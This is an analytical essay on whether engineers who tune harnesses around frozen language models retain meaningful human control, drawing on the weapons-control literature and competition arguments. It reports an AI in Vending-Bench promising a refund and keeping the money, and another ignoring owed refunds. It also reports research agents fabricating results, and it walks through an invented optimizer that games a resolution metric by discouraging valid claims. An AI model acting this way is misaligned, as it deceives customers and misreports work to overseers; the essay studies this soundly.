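# Whether the engineers who configure AI models keep meaningful human control

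## What engineers change around a frozen model, and what it means to control it

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data before release. Most companies that then use the model don't change its weights. A *frozen model* is a trained model whose weights stay fixed while it is in use. A bank's chatbot and a programmer's coding assistant may run on the same frozen model and still behave quite differently, because their engineers built different systems around it.

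People disagree about whether humans still direct the changes made around a frozen model. Optimists say the work requires human judgment throughout, so a model that cannot rewrite its own weights stays under human control. Critics reply that software now proposes and scores many of the changes, that engineers approve whatever raises a score, and that competition leaves them little choice. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact description of the work and a definition of control that a person could fail to meet.

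### The parts that can change

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *harness* for the code that determines what information to store, retrieve and show to the model. Some engineers call it a "scaffold". In its broad sense, the word covers everything around the model that determines what it sees and can do. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user message, and engineers can add worked examples to it. They can also attach a retrieval step, which searches a company's documents and gives the model the relevant passages, or a memory, which carries notes from one conversation to the next. Tools let the model act, for example by looking up an order, running a program or sending a payment. Reasoning settings control how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. Engineers can also swap one frozen model for another.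 *HERO* (2026), a paper on improving AI-written programs, lists other things that a search over harnesses can change, including the order of several calls to the model and a step in which the model checks its own answer.

These changes can matter as much as the model. Lee and colleagues cite a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness alone. In a simpler case from their own experiments, they asked a frozen model to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, choosing from 215 options. It got 7% right without examples in the prompt and 29% with all the available examples.

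They also write the engineer's task as a formula:

H* = the harness H that maximizes the average of r(τ, x)

Here x is a task, τ is the record of the fixed model's attempt at that task inside harness H, and r is a rule that turns the record into a score. The average is over all the tasks the system will face. Only H varies in this formula. The tasks, the model and the scoring rule are inputs that somebody has to choose.

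Keeping the weights fixed is a choice. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a method that changes a small model's weights and harness together. But a company that rents a model from a large developer can usually change only the harness.

### The configuration loop

Engineers rarely get a harness right on the first attempt. They work in a *configuration loop*, in which they choose a goal and a metric, propose a change, evaluate it, decide whether to release it, then monitor the released version and revise it.

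Choosing a goal means deciding what the system is for, and a *metric* is a measured number that stands in for that goal. People have the most freedom in making these choices. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently. Writing the tests forces a team to agree on how the system should handle those cases. Descript, whose assistant helps people edit video, chose three requirements: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. If the team had left out the first, its scores would not have reflected ruined projects.

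An engineer who makes changes by hand usually starts from a failure. The engineer reads a conversation that went wrong, guesses at the cause, and rewrites a sentence of the prompt or adds a tool. This involves deciding which failures deserve attention and which explanation to act on. An *optimizer*, software that proposes and scores new prompts or harnesses with little or no human editing, can take over this work. The engineer then decides what the optimizer may modify and which tasks it uses for scoring.

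To evaluate a change, the team runs the altered system on test tasks and grades the results with code, a second model or human raters. The choices at this step are often not purely technical. If an assistant succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at a task, it is nearly certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, and ten times in a row about 6%. Someone has to decide which figure describes the product, depending on whether one success is enough or every customer must get a correct answer. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. The guide recommends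 distrusting a score until someone has read the transcripts, the full records of what the system did.

At release, a person can ship the change, hold it back, or try it on some users first. One way to try it is an *A/B test*, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the metrics. *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) describes customer-support tests at the ride-hailing company Lyft that connect directly to launch decisions. The more a launch depends on such tests, the more of the release decision the team has already made by writing them.

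Monitoring after release covers error rates, complaints, thumbs-down ratings and samples of real conversations. People choose which signals to watch and what would make them withdraw a version. They can also turn a failure into a new test, which starts the loop again. But problems reach users before engineers hear of them, and user feedback is sparse and skewed toward severe faults.

### An invented example

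In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a support assistant on a frozen model and measures its resolution rate, the share of tickets that close without the customer writing again within a week. With an engineer's hand-written prompt, the assistant resolves 71% of tickets. An optimizer tries several hundred variants overnight and returns one that raises the rate to 78%.

On 1,000 tickets, that makes 70 more resolved. Twenty-five of them come from a real improvement, because the new prompt has the assistant ask for the order number at the start, which saves a round of messages. The other 45 come from an instruction to begin by explaining that refunds take time and require evidence, and by offering advice on caring for the product in the meantime. Customers with valid claims read this and give up. Their tickets close and they don't write again. Without those 45 tickets, the new prompt would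 score 73.5%, still better than the old one, but the 78% figure alone doesn't show that some of the gain came from customers giving up.

An engineer who read the new prompt might notice the line, but it is accurate and looks like ordinary customer information. A manager deciding on release sees 78 against 71 and has no reason to refuse. An A/B test on the same metric would make matters worse by confirming the gain, since real customers give up too. Monitoring might turn up angry reviews some weeks later, from the minority of customers who write them.

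Evaluation is the step that could catch this in time. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a refund request, which passes only if the ticket is resolved *and* the refund is processed. A test like this would fail the optimizer's prompt whenever a customer who was owed a refund didn't get one. The simulated customer has to give up easily, because an insistent one would get the refund and the prompt would pass. The test set also needs customers who are owed nothing, or the optimizer may settle on a prompt that refunds everybody. Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with web search in Claude, where they needed tests for when the model should search and for when it should not. The refund test will exist only if someone decided, when choosing the goal, that the assistant's job includes paying customers what they are owed.

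Something similar has happened in Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, customers in the current version demand refunds, but the headline score is the money left at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record mean balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. As in the retailer's case, the score gives no credit for paying a refund that is owed, but here the model itself withheld the money in pursuit of profit, whereas the retailer's assistant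 follows a prompt that an optimizer wrote.

### Meaningful human control

Someone at the retailer approved the new prompt, so a human was involved, but it is harder to say whether that person was in control. The most developed answer to that question comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

A 2011 British Ministry of Defence paper described a drone that finds a target and waits for a human to authorize the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 responded by demanding "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It set three minimum requirements: operators must have adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a human must take a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information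 and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that some human will always set certain parameters of a mission, and that this alone is not enough.

That last remark applies directly to engineers, because someone who picks a metric and lets an optimizer run has set parameters. The focus on individual attacks applies less well here, since nobody expects a person to approve each of a thousand support replies. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed early on that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without specifying whether they meant control over weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks. For a frozen model, it makes most sense to control changes to the harness, because one change affects every conversation that follows.

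The phrase is still central to the weapons debate. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to act to preserve such control. Three days later, a UN review conference closed without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The states gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draft a text whose legal force remains undecided, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

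Campaigners used "meaningful human control" as a slogan before anyone had a theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one. It builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that process include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

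The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software stand between a person and the final effect. The system must also respond to the relevant facts around it. Whether it meets the condition depends on how it would behave if things were different. The two philosophers illustrate this with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The retailer's metric has the same defect because it measures silence, which usually means a satisfied customer. When a customer has a good claim but little patience, the assistant under the new prompt behaves as though the claim did not matter.

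The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in that case satisfies the condition. At the retailer, an engineer may know about the refund line but consider refund policy another department's responsibility, while the head of customer service owns the policy but has seen only the 78%.

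On this account, a person can control a system without being nearby or acting last. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), which follows the idea from weapons into driving and surgery, distinguishes the close control of a driver from the distant control of designers and regulators. An optimist can therefore fairly reply that a product manager who chose the goal well may control an assistant whose prompt she never reads, provided she understands enough about what it does. But the account gives little weight to presence alone, so a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but not in control.

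Control in this sense does not make a system good. A retailer that set out to suppress refund claims could satisfy both conditions if its managers understood the prompt and its effects, and customers could then hold those managers responsible.

Critics complain, with some justification, that the idea is hard to apply. The two conditions leave open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on context. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) tried to bring the idea closer to engineering practice with four properties that a designer can check. The most useful one here is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. This property is missing when an engineer must sign off on a prompt but has no authority to reject it.

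### Control and oversight

"Oversight" often means much the same as "control" in ordinary talk and in some laws that require oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. *Control* acts before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. *Oversight* happens afterward, or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid the next one. Some oversight is preventive, such as having testers attack a system before launch, but it works only if someone can act on what the testers find. If a reviewer discovers the refund line, for example, someone still has to change the prompt or hold the release to prevent the failure.

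Manheim and Homewood count a system prompt as control because it constrains the model's output in advance. By this definition, a prompt controls the model whether a person or an optimizer wrote it. The retailer therefore had control of its assistant in this technical sense, but could still have lacked meaningful human control if no one both understood the prompt and was responsible for it. People who disagree about frozen models often switch between these two meanings. A model's adherence to its configuration is not evidence that a person's reasons shaped that configuration.

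The pair also bluntly criticize approval steps, saying that a human whose job is to confirm a decision that a computer has already made provides "a veneer of human oversight". They treat the ability to detect failures as indispensable. The manager with two percentages in front of her lacks that ability, however conscientious she is.

### Four questions for any engineer's role

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a supervisor needs in order to reduce risk. They list causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. They have in mind people who watch over a system, and they set engineering decisions aside, but the conditions suit an engineer who approves a change just as well. Together with tracking and tracing they suggest four questions to put to any role in the configuration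 loop:

1. Who sets the goal, including the metric that stands in for it?
2. Who understands the change, both what it does and whom it affects?
3. Who can refuse it?
4. Would another person's judgment have changed the result?

The option to refuse has to be real. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on what the supervisor does. Lacking a real choice also seems to affect how people see their own part in an outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about perception, but the tracing condition depends partly on perception because it requires someone who recognizes that they are answerable for the outcome.

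The fourth question is about *counterfactual influence*, the degree to which an engineer with different judgment would have produced a different outcome. This is more than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons, and a person can meet that requirement even if they could not have brought about any other result. That standard is too lenient for the dispute over frozen models, because the optimists claim that human judgment steers how these systems adapt, and it would be odd to say that of judgment that could not have changed anything.

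Engineers can all make the same decision and still have influence. If ten engineers would all withdraw a prompt that crashes the assistant, their judgment still matters, because an engineer who saw no harm in the crashes would have left the prompt running. Engineers lose their influence when the outcome would be the same whatever they thought. An engineer in that position, who approves whatever the metric or the market favors, is an *executor of selection*.

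Suppose the retailer has a rule that the prompt with the higher resolution rate ships. A more careful engineer reads the refund line, works out how it affects customers, and raises an objection, but the prompt still ships because of the rule. She understands the change but has almost no counterfactual influence over it. Now suppose she adds a test to the evaluation set in which a customer who is owed a refund asks for it once and then stops replying, and failing that test blocks release. The optimizer can run as before, but its 78% prompt no longer ships. A colleague who had not thought of that customer would have let it through.

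## The argument that adapting frozen models needs human judgment

The engineer who adds a refund test to the retailer's evaluation set knows something about the business that appears nowhere in the optimizer's scores, and the assistant changes because she knows it. Optimists think people will keep playing this part wherever companies adapt frozen models. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A frozen model does not learn on the job.
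2. Fitting it to a particular workplace therefore takes work from outside the model.
3. That work needs judgment about goals and context.
4. People supply the judgment.
5. So people direct how the system adapts.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no single author defends all five steps. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argues for the first two and isn't concerned with the last. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that fitting AI to a workplace takes local knowledge, that people will do this work, and that control stays with them. They don't rely on the claim about learning. The combined argument has some links that neither Patel nor Narayanan and Kapoor had to defend.

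### Why the model needs outside help

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel describes spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools for producing his show. He wanted models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. The larger problem was that they didn't improve. A human editor notices small things, learns what the audience likes and gets better over months, while a model starts every session with the abilities it had at release.

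Patel compares rewriting a system prompt to teaching the saxophone through a series of students who each get one attempt. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thinks nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the written notes became.

Models do adjust within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph, the suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. The programming assistant Claude Code compresses long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would often undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it. This is a poor sort of learning, but the system is still adapting, and no person writes the summaries. The argument's first step is therefore easier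 to defend as a claim about the model's weights than about the whole system.

Patel's conclusion is about usefulness. He still hires a human editor, and he guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. To draw a conclusion about control, an optimist needs three more assumptions. The first is that people, rather than more software, will make up for what the model fails to learn. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a reply to the essay. He thought a training loop run by the AI itself could probably handle the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned one into an easy product. The second assumption is that companies will hold back a system until someone has adapted it properly. They may not, and a model that learns nothing can still send payments on its first day. The third is that the people adapting the system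 choose what it is for. Someone who only explains the office's filing conventions to it is adapting it without deciding its purpose.

The saxophone comparison also poses a problem for optimists. The engineer with a prompt is like the teacher with her notes, and Patel complains that the notes convey very little of what the teacher knows. If he is right, human judgment is necessary but reaches the system badly. That counts against meeting the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to people's reasons.

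It is unclear how long the first step will stay true. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he described laboratories training skills such as web browsing and spreadsheet work into models before release. He expected them to announce early versions of continual learning (learning from experience after release) in 2026, and thought a human-level version might take another five to ten years. Others were more confident. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the problem "not as difficult as it seems", and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel titled his 2026 follow-up *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, so he, at least, did not think it had arrived.

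### Who does the fitting

That breakthrough would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that readers who came round to their view after a disappointing model launch may not quite understand it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that capability alone doesn't give a system power. Organizations decide how much authority to give it, and they can keep most of that authority themselves.

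They support the middle steps with a point about tacit knowledge. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so a model can't learn it from text. Trial and correction have to happen sector by sector and, for complex tasks, perhaps separately in each organization. One of their examples of such knowledge involves an older kind of predictive model. A tool from the health-software company Epic predicted sepsis accurately in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Anyone who thought about the order of events on a ward could see that this information arrives too late to be useful, but the test scores didn't reveal the problem.

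Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory work shifted from manual labor toward monitoring machines and responding to breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying tasks because, as in outsourced software development, much of the effort goes into saying exactly what is wanted.

To keep control, they prefer audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong, circuit breakers, actions that people can reverse, and "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires. They prefer these measures to having a person approve every action, because they think that person would end up approving actions without scrutiny or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. These measures also have limits. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) observed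 agents at work in a computational biology laboratory and studied auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering, which means setting the task and permissions in advance. It found each practice necessary but none sufficient, partly because an agent that acts quickly across many systems can spread a small mistake before anyone notices.

Companies will be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes systems harder to understand and control, and that the resulting risks will act as "a natural check" on handing over too much. They expect market forces to provide most of that check, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

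The check is plausible where the company can see its errors and is hurt by them. Doctors noticed when Epic's tool gave them too many false alerts. At the retailer, the harmful change improves the only number anyone watches, so it looks like a success. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem in social media, where harms are hard to trace to the product and, they say, market forces arguably failed. Elsewhere in the essay, they point out that recommendation systems still depend on about a million lines of code apart from the learned model. All that necessary human work did not prevent the outcome they regret.

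### Tasks that software can check and tasks it cannot

Tests of AI agents on research have given new support to the claim that adaptation needs judgment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

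Kapoor's team tested the open-ended side with what it calls a shadow evaluation. The Chinese site Huxiu carried Nature Portfolio's account of it, *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) ("Forget it, AI can't do your research yet"). The team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The original authors then judged the results. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, produced a respectable literature review and even caught some of its own fabrications. But its papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on hypotheses too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. One outside expert thought a stricter harness would fix some of these problems, so the result partly reflects the harness.

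Other tests had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers based on unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Because that gain was measured, difficulty checking results can't fully explain the agents' weakness.

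Agents may do better with newer models, and Kapoor's team plans to repeat its tests. Even if the current results are right, they support human involvement in only part of the engineer's work. Deciding what a support assistant owes its customers is open-ended, so people have a reason to keep choosing the metric. They have much less reason to keep writing the prompts, because proposing a new prompt and scoring it against a fixed set of tasks means optimizing a defined metric, which Owen and Bye list among the things AI can already do.

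Welleck's results also show that work can need judgment without getting it. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. They still looked like follow-up papers, and a laboratory with no expert to read them could have accepted them. The work needed judgment to be done well, but the agents finished it without any. Similarly, the retailer's refund line needed somebody to think about refunds, but it could ship even if nobody did. The claim that this work needs human judgment may mean that people ought to supply it, but the optimists' fourth step requires that they actually do.

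### What fixed weights make easier

Optimists have solid practical arguments about testing and undoing changes. When a team tests a frozen model on Monday, the same weights are still running on Friday. If the model updated itself from every conversation, the test results would apply to a system that no longer existed. Patel expects models that learn on the job to pool what they learn across all their copies, which would make test results go out of date even faster. Fixed weights also mean that if a new prompt causes trouble, engineers can restore the old prompt with the old model and get very nearly the old behavior.

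But they can't restore everything. A memory may have filled up with notes in the meantime, staff may have reorganized their work around the assistant, and a company that rents its model depends on the developer to keep the old version available. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) recommends that company boards treat model updates, changes of provider and new workflow integrations as events that may reopen an approval. On this advice, a board should ask what the system now does and who now relies on it, as well as whether staff followed the procedure. A support assistant that starts by answering questions about delivery and ends up deciding refunds has taken on a new role, even if its weights haven't changed.

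Second, prompts are text, so a person can find a sentence that discourages refund claims, such as one advising customers that refunds take time, then delete it and run the tests again. Nobody can look through billions of weights and find the ones that have the same effect. This is an advantage over retraining only if somebody reads the prompt, has time to do it properly, and recognizes a harmful instruction when it is politely worded.

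The third is a point of logic. An optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, so it needs a score before it can begin, and searching over harnesses can't produce the scoring rule in Lee and colleagues' formula. Software can propose a metric too, but it then needs a standard for choosing between metrics, and that standard has to come from somewhere. Even if it ultimately comes from a person, that person may decide very little. A manager who types "make support better" and accepts the metric that a model drafts has started the process but left almost every choice about customers open.

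### Being needed and being in control

All this may make people necessary to the process without putting them in charge of it. In many countries, a house sale can't go through without a notary, but the notary doesn't choose the buyer or the price. Manheim and Homewood cite a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Under this definition, a notary who can stop a sale after finding a forged signature has some control, but of a narrow kind.

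Let O(j) be the outcome when the engineer's judgment is j, and O(0) the outcome without an engineer. The engineer is *needed* if O(0) is a failure, for instance because nothing ships. She has *counterfactual influence* if changing j changes O(j).

Being needed and having influence can occur separately. Suppose the retailer's rule that the top-scoring prompt ships also requires an engineer's signature. She is needed, because nothing ships without her, but she has no influence. Now suppose the assistant updates itself automatically while a supervisor watches with a working stop button. The assistant would run well without him, so he isn't needed, but what happens to customers depends on what he thinks is worth stopping. Optimists conclude that engineers have influence, but their argument shows, at most, that engineers are needed.

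Another difficulty is that a step may need judgment only until somebody automates it. Working out why a conversation failed, and which sentence of the prompt to change, used to take an experienced engineer. An optimizer can replace her without diagnosing the failure, because it tries several hundred changes and keeps the one that scores best. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote he later published, Narayanan describes software that generates ideas, tests them and keeps what works as "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automatic trial of many settings. He was arguing that such a system would not amount to superintelligence, and he may well be right, but this kind of search was enough to find the refund line.

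*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses chess as evidence. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which a human and a computer played as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. The critic says the human had become useless by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted that the human in such a team can do little better than defer to the computer, but they attributed this to speed, which they said matters in chess but rarely elsewhere. The critic replies that AI also overtook people at predicting the shapes of proteins, which was never done under time pressure.

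Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI can usefully be called smarter than a person who has AI to help. The reply also objects that this makes "human plus AI" the unit of comparison by definition, so any improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the human. The same objection applies to control. A chess player who enters the computer's move belongs to a very strong team, but the game would be the same if a different player entered that move.

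### If only the goal stays human

Defenders can concede all of this and still argue that people will decide what the work is for, even if software writes the prompts, runs the tests and diagnoses the failures. Narayanan's keynote gives the fullest version of this argument. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes understanding the result well enough to answer for it. He says coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with, and that AI is shrinking that third while the other two parts grow. He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the load without lifting it. In another comparison, rowers once both moved and steered the boat, and steering became specialized work when engines replaced rowing. He sees evaluation as the steering of AI development and considers it very resistant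 to automation.

This reply is good but limited. The retailer's refund test was a single decision about what counts as success, and it had more effect than several hundred prompts that the optimizer wrote. Automating the work that carries out a decision doesn't necessarily weaken the decision, and on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account a person can control a system from some distance.

But people often learn what their goals should be by doing the lower-level work. The engineer had read the optimizer's prompt and worked out what it would do, which is how she thought of the customer who asks once and gives up. If nobody reads the prompts, the person setting the goal may never find out that it is incomplete. Narayanan warns that using agents as black boxes will lead people to give up control gradually, and that relying on AI for tasks one hasn't mastered erodes whatever skill one had.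 He describes putting about ten hours a week into learning and trying new ways of working, but a support manager with a release due on Friday may not have that much time.

People can also let AI set the goals. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that chief executives could defer even high-level strategy to a collection of narrow tools, with no single powerful AI involved. Narayanan says a future in which AI runs companies would be "already dystopian", however well the AI behaved, and that people should use policy and politics to prevent it, though success is not guaranteed. So when he and Kapoor say that control will stay with people, they are partly urging people to keep it. The 2025 essay says that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription.

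The prescription may be sound, but it leaves open how much the people at the top choose their goals. A manager might adopt resolution rate as the goal simply because the support software displays it on the first screen. She has formally set the goal, but most other managers with the same software would have set the same one.

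## The argument that competition decides what engineers deploy

Suppose one retail manager does question the number on her screen. She replaces resolution rate with a goal that includes paying refunds, adds the refund test, and blocks the 78% prompt. A competitor ships a similar prompt, pays fewer refunds, and uses the savings to cut prices. If shoppers follow the lower prices, more of them deal with an assistant that discourages valid claims. The manager has counterfactual influence over her own assistant, but much less over how support assistants in general treat people.

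Critics who argue from competition can accept much of what the optimists say about judgment, including that people may choose goals and metrics freely and even carefully. They claim that competition determines which of those choices last and spread.

### How selection among firms works

The process has four steps:

1. Companies configure their assistants differently, whether by judgment, automated search or accident.
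2. Some configurations earn more or cost less than others.
3. The companies that use them grow faster, or other companies copy them.
4. A growing share of customers deals with those configurations.

Nobody has to intend the result. A company might adopt a prompt because it sounds polite and never find out that the prompt saves money by discouraging people from claiming refunds. Automated search for prompts can spread in the same way if it costs less than paying engineers to write them.

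The idea goes back to *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Economics textbooks assumed that firms choose whatever action brings the most profit. Armen Alchian objected that under uncertainty every action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap, so a firm can't know in advance which action will be most profitable. He argued that economists can still predict what kinds of firm will survive, because only firms that make a profit do, whatever their owners were thinking.

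Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the stations moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveler had changed course.

Real firms think, and Alchian adds this to the model. They copy whatever their successful competitors have in common. Copying also spares managers from making decisions of their own that would be "inexcusable" if they turned out badly. Some firms copy imperfectly and stumble on something better, which others then copy. Imitation corresponds to heredity in biology, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

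This kind of selection is hard to detect by asking people about their decisions. Alchian imagines that wages rise and every businessman says he has kept the same number of workers. Firms that happen to use less labor still have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labor than before. Engineers could likewise report truthfully that they used their own judgment on every release while the industry's assistants drifted toward whatever was most profitable.

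Alchian doubted that a firm could find its best course by trial and error, because conditions change between trials and spoil the comparison. Software companies can avoid much of this problem with A/B tests, which run the versions being compared at the same time. Some of the selection that Alchian attributed to bankruptcy can now happen inside a single company within weeks, based on whatever metric the company has picked.

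### When companies need fewer people

Alchian wrote about firms that relied on human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what competition might do once firms no longer need much of it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and both have depended on people to do the work. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Countries that live largely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI does most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues expect other governments, and companies too, to need people less and to serve them less well.

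Human workers also have some discretion. Officials interpret the rules they apply, and soldiers can refuse an order. A support agent at the retailer has a little of the same power, since she can tell a customer how to claim a refund even if her script discourages it. An assistant that reliably follows its prompt won't do this, so replacing the agent with one makes it more important that somebody reads the prompt before it ships.

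Competition makes that reading harder to defend. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, and may eventually be unable to compete. AI systems can decide faster, work without rest, and run in as many copies as a company can pay for. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies stop developing human skills that they expect to automate. A retailer that expects an optimizer to write all its prompts has little reason to train anyone to read them, so it may have nobody who can review them if it later wants to bring back human review.

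These are predictions, and the paper doesn't measure how much a company loses through oversight, which surely varies. If reading a new prompt delays a monthly release by a day, the retailer loses one day of the improvement. But if an optimizer produces a better candidate every hour, a team that reads each one carefully will soon fall far behind. The argument is strongest where companies change their harnesses often and each change earns something.

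Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition constrains outcomes on a large scale even if everyone is free, for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. The manager's situation fits this argument. She is free to refuse the prompt today, and her customers are better off because she did, but we can't infer from her freedom what most customers will be dealing with in ten years.

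In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applies selection to AI systems themselves. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, he expects evolutionary pressure to favor selfish species, probably including future AIs, and thinks this may lead to human extinction. The argument about support assistants requires much weaker assumptions. A prompt that wears customers down can spread because it saves money, even if the model has no aims of its own.

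### Two groups of firms

A small model shows how much can follow from a modest difference in growth. Imagine two groups of firms with equal total revenue. The *shippers* always release the version that scores highest on the metric, and their revenue grows 10% a quarter. The *refusers* hold back some of the winning versions because of what those versions do to customers, and they grow 7%. After n quarters:

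refusers' share = 1.07ⁿ / (1.07ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ)

The refusers start with 50% of the market. They have about 42% after three years and about 25% after ten. By then their revenue is 15 times what it was at the start, so they haven't failed in any ordinary sense. But the shippers' revenue is 45 times what it was, so three quarters of the business goes through assistants that nobody would have held back for the customers' sake.

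The result depends heavily on the growth gap. The shippers grow 10% a quarter in every row of this table:

| Refusers' quarterly growth | Refusers' share after 12 quarters | After 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 47% | 41% |
| 7% | 42% | 25% |
| 4% | 34% | 10% |

A gap in growth of three points a quarter is large, equivalent to about 46% a year compared with 31%. One line about refunds is unlikely to account for all of it, though many refusals over many products might. With a one-point gap, the refusers still have about two fifths of the market after a decade, and much else could happen to both groups in that time.

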